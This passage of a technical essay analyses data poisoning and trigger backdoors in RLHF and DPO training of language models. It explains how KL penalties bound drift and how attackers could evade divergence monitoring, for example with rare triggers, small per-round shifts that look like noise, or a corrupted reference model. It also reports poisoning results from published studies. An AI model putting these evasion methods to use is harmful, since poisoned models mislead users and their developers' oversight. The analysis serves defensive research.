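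A weak KL penalty can fail even when the reward has a light tail under the reference policy. Suppose poisoned labels train a reward model to add 0.1 for each repetition of some phrase, and each further repetition is half as likely under the reference, which gives the reward an exponential tail. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of each extra repetition by $0.5 \times e^{0.1/0.1}$, or 1.36, so it mostly repeats the phrase up to the length limit. If the reward model adds only 0.05 per repetition, the factor is 0.82 and long runs stay rare. The policy with the 0.1 bonus would have a very large KL divergence from the reference, so monitoring the divergence would catch it.

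An attacker who can alter the reward model's scores has an easier route. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a reward model's tails heavier by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This changes no ranking, so the reward model's measured accuracy at picking the better of two responses would stay the same. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the altered scores. With a KL penalty, the relationship between reward and divergence was unstable, and a higher training reward did not reliably mean a higher score from a stronger, separate reward model. Penalties that weigh large probability ratios more heavily gave smoother results. The experiment shows that heavy tails can cause trouble in practice, but the researchers created those tails deliberately.

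Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward rules out infinite gains. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a training reward bounded between 0 and 1 and attributes its method's stability to this bound. A bounded reward restores the cap, though the cap is loose at low $\beta$. Bounding also has a drawback when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

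Extreme rewards are also conspicuous. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same results, objected that training has to sample the extreme responses to learn them, and that rewards large enough to matter despite their rarity should be trivial to catch as outliers. The post had said it was impossible to recognize such a policy from its actions alone, and its author changed "impossible" to "difficult" after this exchange. Heavy tails seem a poor choice for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, since the attack in the previous section's worked example needed only an unremarkable shift of 1 in the reward gap.

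### Averages over prompts

A backdoor tied to a trigger phrase is a more practical way to hide harm while keeping the divergence low. A language model's divergence is normally averaged over prompts as well as responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) and *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) both define it this way.

Suppose a developer accepts any policy whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.1 nats, and a trigger appears in 1 of every 1,000 prompts. If the policy matches the reference on all other prompts, its divergence on triggered prompts can reach 100 nats. The policy could then always respond to the trigger with an output to which the reference assigns a probability of $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so the limit places practically no restriction on what the model does when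 triggered.

Estimating the average from samples makes detection harder still. A batch of 512 prompts has a 60% chance of containing no trigger. If the trigger is an odd phrase that only the attacker uses, it may never appear in the developer's prompts. In that case, the measured divergence will be zero no matter how the model responds to the trigger.

The same dilution can happen within one prompt, because the divergence also averages over responses. Song and colleagues note that when the divergence is $\varepsilon$, a response with probability $\pi(y)$ under the policy can be up to $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y)}$ times as likely as under the reference. With a divergence of 0.1 nats, this factor can reach about 22,000 for a response that the policy gives 1% of the time, and $e^{100}$ for one that it gives 0.1% of the time. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise notes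 that limiting the divergence does not guarantee a bounded ratio between the policy and reference probabilities.

A separate KL limit for each prompt, which Zhang, Li and colleagues assume in their theory, would stop a policy from offsetting high divergence on triggered prompts with low divergence on ordinary ones. A penalty with a fixed $\beta$ also stops this, because its objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each prompt, so the optimal policy for one prompt doesn't depend on the divergence on the others. The cap on odds therefore also holds on a triggered prompt, with $\Delta$ now the largest reward shift on that prompt.

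This advantage weakens if developers adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, which Kwa and colleagues describe as a common practice. The penalty then works much like a limit on average divergence. If ordinary feedback mostly agrees with the reference policy, $\beta$ has to fall a long way before the average reaches the target, and the lower $\beta$ also weakens the penalty on triggered prompts.

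Even with a fixed $\beta$, the penalty fails when no clean data counteract the attacker's reward. The fitted reward gap between two responses is the log odds of the labels, so if every label favors the same response, no finite gap is the best fit. Song and colleagues make the corresponding theoretical point that deterministic preferences imply an unbounded reward. On triggered prompts, every label may come from the attacker, in which case neither $\Delta$ nor the drift is bounded at the optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, the damage is limited because training stops and because the model may generalize from clean labels on similar prompts.

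### What poisoning experiments found

Experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues show the contrast between contested and uncontested prompts. They compared backdoors with attacks that flip labels but leave the prompts unchanged. On Mistral 7B, random flips with a trigger did more damage than carefully chosen flips without one. Attacks without a trigger needed far more data. With these attacks, poisoning a chosen 25% of the data had the same effect as poisoning a random 50%. Without a trigger, the flipped labels compete with clean labels on the same kinds of prompt.

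With a trigger, poisoning a fraction of a percent of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed when the examples were chosen carefully. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B after five epochs of DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. The first score is GPT-4's rating of how harmful the responses were, from 1 to 5, and the second is the reward-model measure of attack success used in the $\beta$ experiments.

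| Share of data poisoned | Choice of examples | GPT-4 harmfulness rating | Reward-model attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | random | 2.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | selected | 3.42 | 2.46 |
| 4% | random | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| 4% | selected | 4.24 | 5.55 |

The 0.5% amounts to about 212 comparisons. To select them, the attacker needs a model trained on the clean data. The best choices differed between models, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two models tested. An attacker who guesses the wrong model may therefore lose much of the benefit. Planting a trigger also requires editing prompts, which an annotator who can only choose between responses can't do. Such an annotator could still target a rare topic on which few others give feedback.

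Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison only 0.5% of the data when they selected the examples for DPO, and they contrast this with earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, where backdoors in models trained with PPO needed at least 4%. Random poisoning of DPO also needed 4% to 5%, so most of the difference comes from selecting the examples, and the comparison doesn't establish that PPO's explicit KL penalty protects better. Rando and Tramèr found that selecting examples by reward gap didn't help, but that selection rule differs from the one Pathmanathan and colleagues used.

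The published version of *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025) also tried to find the poisoned examples with a method that works on image classifiers, where poisoned data separate from clean data in the model's internal representations. The language models showed no such separation, even with 5% of the data poisoned.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with DPO. In one attack, 3% of the data was poisoned so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular brand, politician or political topic. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 in Qwen-1.5-14B, the smallest and largest increases. Larger models were not consistently safer. Without the trigger, the rate in most models stayed within about two points of a clean model's. These results suggest that monitoring on ordinary prompts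 would reveal little, although a rate of mentions is not a KL divergence.

Backdoors can also spread to prompts that the attacker never poisoned. Fu and colleagues added the current year to prompts and poisoned the ones dated 2024 and 2025. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 on clean years to 27 on the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, which had not appeared in training. The exact optimum treats each prompt separately, but a neural network shares its weights across prompts, so a reward shift on some prompts can change the model's responses to many.

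These experiments provide little evidence about how much a stronger penalty would help, because PoisonBench compares models and training methods instead of values of $\beta$. Among the methods, identity preference optimization (IPO) was the most robust on Llama 2 7B, with an average attack score of 22.7 against 30.0 for DPO. IPO's objective targets a finite gap between two responses even when the labels are unanimous, which may explain part of the difference. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO overfits less.

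### DPO and responses outside the data

The cap also depends on training enforcing the penalty on every response the policy might give. RLHF comes close to this because it samples from the current policy, but DPO's loss covers only the responses in its dataset.

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses. The reference gives A and B a probability of about 50% each and gives C 0.01%. The dataset compares only A with B, and the labels are evenly split. DPO's loss depends only on how A's probability changes relative to B's, so the reference already achieves the lowest possible loss. A policy that gives A and B 1% each and C 98% achieves the same loss, although its divergence from the reference is 8.9 nats. If the reference gave C no probability, the divergence would be infinite. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can produce policies with infinite divergence when the data leave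 out responses in this way, whereas RLHF controls the divergence directly.

This also weakens the bound on drift. Clean and corrupted DPO runs can end with different probabilities for C even though no label, honest or flipped, involved C. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which raises the probability of other responses. In a real network, the increase usually doesn't go to an arbitrary response, because training starts from the reference and the network generalizes from the training pairs, but neither effect guarantees this.

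Song and colleagues propose HyPO, a partial fix that needs no extra labels. It learns preferences from the dataset as DPO does and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the policy. On a summarization task, it beat DPO on quality and stayed closer to the reference policy. The fresh samples restore the penalty on responses outside the dataset, but they don't help with triggers unless the prompts used for sampling include them.

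### A chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak, and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2.$$

Up to constants, the chi-squared divergence is the average ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while KL is the average logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a policy gives a response half the time and the reference gives it once in a million. The KL divergence is 6.2 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 125,000. In the trigger example, an average chi-squared budget of 0.1 would allow 100 units on triggered prompts. The policy could then give the same response to a triggered prompt every time only if the response's reference probability was at least 0.5%. Under a KL budget of the same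 size, that minimum would be $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, keeps DPO's loss but replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This corresponds to penalizing both the KL and χ² divergences with weight $\beta$. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most roughly $1 + R/\beta$. With KL alone, the factor can be as large as $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are roughly 11 with both penalties and 22,000 with KL alone.

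Solving for the optimum in a few cases shows what this means for poisoning. Each case uses $\beta = 0.1$ and a prompt with one harmful response, and all the other responses have equal rewards.

| Case | KL penalty | KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker raises the reward of a response at 1% in the reference by 1 | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| Honest labels lower the reward of a response at 30% in the reference by 1 | 0.002% | 0.008% |
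| Reward gap needed to take a response from 1% to 50% | 0.46 | 5.4 |

The added chi-squared term makes it much harder to promote a rare response but, unlike a larger $\beta$, only slightly weakens honest feedback's ability to suppress a common one. However, honest feedback also can't easily promote good responses that are rare under the reference. The term protects less against a harmful response that is already common under the reference, because that response can become dominant without a large probability ratio.

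Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough honestly labeled comparisons, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference covers reasonably well. This guarantee is about learning from limited data, not about poisoning. In one constructed example, χPO's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only like $1/\log n$, even with the best choice of $\beta$. In summarization experiments, the two methods did about equally well after one epoch at $\beta = 0.05$. At $\beta = 0.005$, χPO's summaries won 50.6% of comparisons after one epoch and DPO's won 14.7%. After four epochs, the figures were 51.6% and 0.5%.

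Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *SquareχPO*, extend the guarantee to corrupted labels. They point out that DPO's loss on a single pair has no upper limit, so a corrupted label may have an outsized effect, and they replace that loss with a squared error that never exceeds 1. If each label is corrupt with probability $\alpha$, the remaining error includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ that more data cannot remove. With rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier on this term is at least $e^2$, or about 7.4, before other constants, so at $\alpha = 0.5\%$ the bound allows a loss of about half the reward range.

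Their model also assumes that each label is flipped independently with the same probability, so it doesn't cover an attacker who concentrates the flips on one topic or trigger.

### A reference that is already corrupted

Every penalty described so far keeps the policy near the reference, which helps only if the reference behaves well. The reference might be an SFT model trained on poisoned examples, or one built from a downloaded model with a hidden backdoor. Suppose it gives a harmful response 90% of the time when a trigger appears. If the preference data contain no prompts with the trigger, and nothing learned from other prompts generalizes to them, all responses to those prompts have equal reward. The optimal policy is the reference reweighted by reward, so it still gives the harmful response 90% of the time.

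Honest labels on triggered prompts can remove the behavior, but the KL penalty makes this harder. Reducing the probability of the harmful response from 90% to 1% takes a reward gap of $6.8\beta$. Labels would have to favor the harmless response 66% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, and 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 1$. A larger $\beta$ therefore protects better against poisoned feedback, but it also makes harmful behavior already in the reference policy harder to remove.

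The chi-squared term makes this problem worse by raising the necessary gap from $6.8\beta$ to $16.7\beta$, because the harmless responses now start from only 10% and must become almost ten times as likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the required share of labels rises from 66% to 84%. These figures come from the formulas for the optimum. PoisonBench doesn't test this case, because it corrupts only the preference data and leaves supervised fine-tuning clean.

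A reference policy can also be unreliable when no one has tampered with it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observe that the usual base model is a predictor of text, not a policy that anyone has reason to trust. They prove that if the reference is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, a KL constraint no longer reliably controls a sufficiently advanced agent. They considered systems at the time too weak to show this failure precisely, but an experiment with a fine-tuned language model suggested that it could matter in practice.

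Monitoring the divergence doesn't reveal a corrupted reference, because a policy that preserves the backdoor exactly has zero divergence, while one repaired by honest feedback has a positive divergence. In the example above, repairing the response to the triggered prompt produces a divergence of 2.2 nats on that prompt.

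## What a moving reference does to the cap

If developers replace the reference policy after every round, poisoned feedback can corrupt the reference even when the original was clean. The single-round bound still holds within each round, but it no longer limits total drift.

### The optimum after several rounds

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy before preference training begins, and let $r_t$ be the reward in round $t$. Assume, as before, that every round reaches the exact optimum. With a fixed reference, each round reweights $\pi_0$ afresh, so after round $T$

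$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r_T(y)/\beta}.$$

This formula uses only the latest reward. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes online learning of this kind, with a single reference policy that the learner is given at the start.

With a moving reference, the first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta}$. The second round reweights $\pi_1$ instead of $\pi_0$, which gives $\pi_2 \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$. Each further round adds its reward to the exponent:

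$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y) + r_2(y) + \dots + r_T(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, derive this formula for models that answer questions about images. They consider it an advantage because it splits one difficult optimization into a series of easier ones whose rewards add up. Any shifts an attacker makes to those rewards also add up.

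*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards and helps explain the difference. In its model, the KL penalty pulls the log odds of a bad answer back toward their value under the reference, at a rate of $\beta$ times the distance between them. If corrupted feedback pushes the log odds up at a constant rate $g$ and the reference is fixed, they settle $g/\beta$ above the reference value, where the pull balances the push. Replacing the reference with the current policy cuts the distance to zero, so the pull vanishes and the same push can raise the log odds by another $g/\beta$.

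Keeping the original reference doesn't help if the rewards still add up. The same choice of reference arises in the expert-advice problem, where a learner repeatedly divides its trust among several experts and then sees how each performed. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020) note in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* that, with a constant step size, staying close to the starting point while summing all past losses gives exactly the same result as staying close to the latest position. A developer who kept $\pi_0$ as the reference but summed the reward models from all rounds would therefore end up with the moving-reference policy. Pooling the labels and fitting one reward model to them is different, because more labels on the same pair make the estimated reward gap more precise without multiplying it.

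### One poisoned round

Suppose a prompt has one harmless and one harmful response, and $\pi_0$ gives the harmful one a probability of 1%. Honest labelers are evenly split. The attacker corrupts only the first round, where 73% of the labels favor the harmful response, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Nine clean rounds follow. Every round has the same number of comparisons and uses $\beta = 1$. The formulas give the following probabilities for the harmful response after round ten.

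| | Train on newest labels only | Train on all labels so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Moving reference | 2.7% | 14% |

If the reference is fixed and developers train only on new labels, one clean round removes the attack completely. If they keep all the labels, the new ones dilute the flipped ones until, by round ten, only 52.3% of the pool favors the harmful response.

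With a moving reference and only new labels, the original shift never goes away, because the clean rounds don't counteract it. Keeping the old labels makes this much worse. DPO treats a policy identical to its reference as having no preference, so after each reset the policy learns the same flipped labels again, adding to the earlier shift. The gap is 1 in the first round, 0.47 in the second and 0.31 in the third, and the ten gaps add up to 2.8.

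Real training would blur these differences, because a run that starts from the last round's weights and stops early could keep some of the old corruption even with a fixed reference. Roe and colleagues avoided this in one version of their experiments by restarting every cycle from the initial model, and the two traits they tested there did not amplify.

### How the bounds grow

Now let the attacker act in every round, with a reward shift $\delta_t$ of size at most $\Delta$ in round $t$. With a fixed reference, the limits on drift after round $T$ are the same as after round one: a factor of $e^{2\Delta/\beta}$ on the odds and $\Delta^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats of KL divergence. (If developers pool the data, $\Delta$ has to cover the shift that all the corrupted labels in the pool produce together.)

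With a moving reference, the shifts add up to a total of as much as $T\Delta$ for each response. Putting that total into the single-round formulas gives

$$\frac{\pi'_T(y_1)/\pi'_T(y_2)}{\pi_T(y_1)/\pi_T(y_2)} \le e^{2T\Delta/\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi'_T) \le \frac{T^2 \Delta^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The exponent in the odds bound grows linearly with the number of rounds, and the KL bound grows with the square of that number. The attacker reaches the odds bound by pushing the same two responses in the same directions every round. If training continues indefinitely, the penalty does not limit the attacker's total influence.

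These bounds assume that honest feedback produces the same rewards in the clean and corrupted sequences. This assumption is reasonable if the Bradley-Terry model holds and every relevant pair gets enough labels, but it can fail when the policy's samples determine what people compare.

If every round has the same reward, $T$ rounds with a moving reference have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/T$. Fu and Xue run three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$. With equal rewards, that would be equivalent to one round at $\beta \approx 0.033$, where a change of 1 in the reward gap multiplies the odds by about $10^{13}$. Without the number of rounds, the nominal value of $\beta$ is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a moving reference holds the policy near the original model.

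Bounding the reward doesn't restore a fixed cap either. With rewards between 0 and 1, one round can change a response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference, but over $T$ rounds the limit grows to $e^{T/\beta}$. The chi-squared penalty also loses its advantage quickly. In the earlier example at $\beta = 0.1$, it held a promoted response to 8.7% where the KL penalty alone allowed 99.6%. If the attacker repeats the same shift with a moving reference, the response reaches 65% after the second round and more than 99.9% after the third.

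An attacker can also spread a large shift over many rounds. Widening a gap by 0.1 in each of ten rounds has the same final effect as widening it by 1 all at once. If honest labels are evenly split, the slower attack needs only 52.5% of labels in each round to favor the harmful response, instead of 73% in a single round. In a small sample, that imbalance is easy to mistake for noise.

### A ten-round example

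In the earlier worked example, the single-round attack at $\beta = 1$ looked harmless. The attacker widened the reward gap in favor of a harmful response by 1, which raised that response's probability from 1% to 2.7%. The table shows what happens if the attacker does this in every round and honest feedback favors neither response.

| Round | Harmful response, fixed reference | Harmful response, moving reference | Divergence from that round's moving reference | Divergence from $\pi_0$, moving reference |
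|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17% | 0.06 nats | 0.33 nats |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60% | 0.12 nats | 2.1 nats |
| 10 | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0.003 nats | 4.6 nats |

After ten rounds, the model gives the harmful response as often as it did after one round at $\beta = 0.1$. The divergence from the current reference doesn't look alarming in any single round. It peaks at 0.12 nats in round five and is close to zero in round ten, because the model already gives the harmful response almost every time and there is little probability left to move.

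Adding up the divergences of the separate rounds doesn't reveal the problem either, because over ten rounds they total only 0.49 nats, about a ninth of the policy's actual divergence from $\pi_0$. KL divergence isn't additive along a path, so many small steps in the same direction can produce a total divergence far larger than the sum of the individual ones. Li and colleagues point out that resetting the reference returns the penalty to zero at the start of each stage, and they say that this prevents divergence from accumulating across stages. Resetting stops only the penalty from accumulating, since the policy keeps moving away from the original model.

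### Honest feedback accumulates too

The ten-round example is unfavorable to moving references because honest labelers have no preference in it. When they do have a preference, a moving reference strengthens their feedback too. In the earlier example at $\beta = 1$, an honest reward gap of 1 reduced the probability of a harmful response only from 30% to 13.6%. With a fixed reference, the probability stays at 13.6% in later rounds, but with a moving reference it falls to 0.3% after five rounds. A moving reference therefore lets developers remove the original model's bad behavior without choosing a $\beta$ so low that a single round becomes dangerous.

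Li and colleagues moved the reference for a related reason. DPO's loss becomes nearly flat once the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response far enough above their value under the reference. If that response is extremely rare under a fixed reference, training can stall while it is still uncommon. Updating the reference restores the gradient. On one benchmark, the share of responses in which their smallest, oldest model described objects that weren't in the image fell from 56% to 29%, 26% and 21% over three stages, though each stage also used new data. A moving reference also helped stabilize the *PrefPI* baseline, but it was combined with gradient clipping and averaged weights, so its own contribution is unclear.

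But under a fixed reference, the flattening of the loss also stops a poisoned label from moving the policy any further. Resetting the reference lets both honest and poisoned labels move the policy again.

Which side wins depends on the balance between them. Suppose honest feedback contributes a gap of $g$ against the harmful response in every round, and the attacker adds a shift of 1 in its favor in half of the rounds. The average change in the response's log odds is then $(0.5 - g)/\beta$ per round. Starting from 1% at $\beta = 1$, the outcomes are:

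| Honest gap $g$ | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.007% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.4 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |

A small difference in honest feedback reverses the long-run result, while $\beta$ only sets how fast the policy gets there. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $g = 0.4$, the harmful response reaches 99.6% in ten rounds instead of a hundred. With a fixed reference and only new labels, the harmful response's probability under the same attack at $\beta = 1$ would move between 0.7% and 1.8% indefinitely, depending on whether the attacker had corrupted the latest round.

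Even when honest feedback outweighs the poisoned feedback, the poisoned model can be much worse than a clean one. With $g = 0.6$, the probability of the harmful response falls to 0.4% after ten rounds, even as the drift keeps growing. Without the attack, it would have fallen to 0.0025%.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a related long-run result for identity preference optimization (IPO) in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. If preferences put the responses in a sufficiently consistent order and each round's policy becomes the next reference, the policy eventually gives the top response every time. This happens even when the margin of preference is small, and a stronger KL penalty only delays it. Their theorem doesn't involve an attacker, but it would apply to a harmful response if corrupted labels kept that response at the top of such an order in every round.

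Their results also show that preferences may not produce a winner. Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by equal margins. With a moving reference and some sampling from the current policy, a policy that starts slightly off balance keeps cycling among the three, however strong the penalty. Disagreement among honest labelers can create such a cycle, and an attacker could create one by reversing the labels on a single pair in an ordinary ranking of three responses.

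#### When the attack stops

A limited attack is less serious if honest feedback continues after it. Amir and colleagues study an attacker who may adapt to the learner's past choices but has a fixed budget $C$ for altering the losses it sees. With $N$ experts, a gap of $g$ between the best and the second best, and a suitable constant step size, they prove that the learner's expected excess loss over all rounds is at most

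$$\frac{4\log N}{g} + 4C.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so an attacker with a finite budget can't do unlimited damage. This is the best formal support for relying on honest feedback, but it requires the learner to see how every expert performed in every round, including experts it no longer trusts. In preference training, honest labelers may never see the relevant prompt, let alone the harmful response, in which case the gap $g$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

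Recovery can also be slow. Suppose the attacker adds a shift of 1 in each of ten rounds, against an honest gap of 0.5. With a moving reference at $\beta = 1$, the probability of the harmful response rises from 1% to 60% and takes ten clean rounds to return to 1%. With a fixed reference and only new labels in each round, it stays at 1.6% during the attack and falls to 0.6% after the first clean round.

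The timing of an attack matters more if $\beta$ increases over time. With a moving reference, each round's reward keeps the weight it had in that round. A shift of 1 in the gap at $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds by 7.4, and raising $\beta$ to 2 later does not change that factor. If developers summed the rewards and applied them to $\pi_0$ at the current $\beta$, the factor would fall to 1.6.

Amir and colleagues prove that this difference can substantially increase the learner's loss. They let the step size shrink over time, which corresponds to a rising $\beta$, and have the attacker use the whole budget in the opening rounds. If the learner has no useful advance limits on $C$ or $g$, its loss when anchored to its latest position grows at least as fast as $C/g$, or exponentially in $\sqrt{C}$. When anchored to the starting point, it loses only an amount proportional to $C$, plus the $\log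 N/g$ term. At a gap of 0.05, dividing by $g$ makes the loss from corruption 20 times as large, before constants. In their simulations, the moving anchor did better without corruption and substantially worse with it.

### Why aligned errors do not average out

An established result in reinforcement learning seems to contradict this. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) studies algorithms that repeatedly estimate the value of each action and update the policy with a KL penalty toward the previous policy. It proves that the penalty implicitly averages the estimates, so estimation errors tend to average out instead of accumulating. The policy it analyzes has the same form as the moving-reference optimum, with a sum of past value estimates in place of the sum of rewards.

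Summing feedback over many rounds can reduce the relative effect of random errors, as averaging does, because the honest signal grows faster than the errors. Suppose honest feedback contributes a gap of 0.5 against a harmful response in every round, and each round also has an independent error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. After 100 rounds, the honest contributions total 50, while the errors typically total about 10 in either direction. The error has fallen from twice the signal in the first round to about a fifth of it. An attacker who contributes +1 in every round adds 100, which is still twice the honest total.

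Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, restate the bound of Vieillard and colleagues. After $k$ updates, its error term is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{k} \epsilon_j \Big\|_\infty,$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the error in update $j$ and the bars take the largest absolute value over all situations and actions. The errors add before the bars are applied, so positive and negative ones can cancel. A sufficient condition is that each error has an average of zero given everything that came before. An attacker who pushes one response upward in every round breaks this condition, and the term doesn't shrink.

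Errors can fail to cancel even without an attacker. Kitamura and colleagues give an example where the error is zero except at every hundredth update, when it takes a random value between 0 and 100. In simulated mazes with these errors, the policy oscillated and failed to converge under a weak KL penalty. Under stronger penalties, it reached the best policy, but much more slowly. Occasional poisoned rounds have a similar pattern, with long gaps between errors that always point the same way.

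Later work hasn't removed this limitation. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova et al., 2025) obtains the averaging effect when the KL penalty applies only to the policy update, which is closer to preference training, but its bound also improves only to the extent that errors cancel. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies deliberate manipulation. Multiplicative weights is the expert-advice version of the moving-reference update, and it multiplies each expert's weight by an exponential factor after every round. When one of two experts is malicious, the standard algorithm can't resist the corruption, though an adaptive version does better.

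Averaging also helps only when there is an honest signal. If honest labelers have no preference between two responses, 100 independent errors of size 1 still move the log odds by about 10 at $\beta = 1$, enough to take a response from 1% to 99.6% or almost eliminate it. This may be partly why Fu and Xue describe random label noise as accumulating through the reference, despite the proof that errors average out. Random errors shrink relative to a growing honest signal, but the total distance they move the policy still grows.

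### Sampling from the current policy

Drift can build on itself in a second way when the current policy generates the responses that people label. As the policy drifts, behavior that was once too rare to be labeled can become common enough for an attacker to reward.

Hillel and colleagues studied a malicious user who can only upvote what the model produces. Suppose this attacker sees 100 responses per round, and a harmful response starts with a probability of 0.1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that seeing the harmful response at least once in a round lets the attacker widen the response's reward gap by 1, that honest labels don't oppose this, and that $\beta = 1$. With a moving reference, each successful round raises the chance of another.

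| Successful rounds so far | Probability of harmful response | Chance of seeing it in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.73% | 52% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 86% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 99.5% |

The first success takes about ten rounds on average, but by the fifth success the attacker hardly has to wait. A fixed reference limits this feedback but doesn't eliminate it, because the current policy still supplies the samples. If training uses only the newest labels, the probability of the harmful response never exceeds 0.27% with a fixed reference, and the attacker's chance of seeing it in any round never exceeds 24%.

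When harmful responses become more frequent, honest labelers also have more chances to reject them. This may stop the process early on ordinary prompts, but it doesn't help on prompts that only the attacker uses.

Sampling can also put a fixed reference at a disadvantage. Suppose honest labels make a harmful response so rare that it doesn't appear among the next round's samples. If developers discard old comparisons, the new reward contains no information against it. If that reward scores all responses equally, the optimum under a fixed reference returns the response to its original odds. A moving reference would preserve the earlier correction, and so would training against a fixed reference on all the labels so far, as in Dong and colleagues' pipeline.

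The mix of samples can also change how strongly the same preferences affect training. IPO scores each response by its average win rate against the responses in the sample. For example, the recorded labels might favor a harmful response A over a good response B 73% of the time, while A beats a poor response C in 99.3% of comparisons and B beats it in 98.2%. When C makes up 90% of the samples, the average win rates of A and B differ by only 0.03. Once training has reduced C to 10%, they differ by 0.21, about six times as much, even though the preferences haven't changed.

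Chen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of consistent preferences, sampling more from highly ranked responses widens the gaps among them. DPO avoids this effect if the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, since the reward gap between A and B is then 1 whatever else is in the sample. Chen and colleagues also show that a similar dependence on the sample can arise for DPO when the labels don't fit the model.

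The formulas treat each response separately, so in them rewarding one response does not make related responses more common. But neural networks generalize, and an attacker might exploit this by first rewarding a mild version of some behavior and waiting for more extreme versions to appear in the samples. With a moving reference, the penalty at each step would not count the drift from earlier steps.

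## How many corrupted labels a given drift costs

The bounds so far start from a reward shift of a given size, but an attacker has to produce that shift by corrupting labels. In the simplest case, the data contain $n$ comparisons between a harmful and a harmless response to one prompt. Honest labels are evenly split, and no other data bear on the pair. The fitted reward gap is the log odds of the labels, so creating a gap of $G$ takes

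$$F = n\left(\sigma(G) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

flips. With 1,000 comparisons, moving the harmful response from 1% to 50%, which requires a gap of $\beta \log 99$, takes 490 flips at $\beta = 1$, 113 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 23 at $\beta = 0.02$.

In real data, comparisons about different prompts share features, so flipping a label on one prompt affects others. Some attackers can also add comparisons of their own. Theorists have analyzed both complications, but only for models much simpler than a neural network.

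### What one flip does

Yang and colleagues study label flips for log-linear policies, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}$ and $\psi$ is a fixed feature vector with length at most 1. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Their DPO loss adds a ridge term, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$, which penalizes moving the weights away from those of the reference policy.

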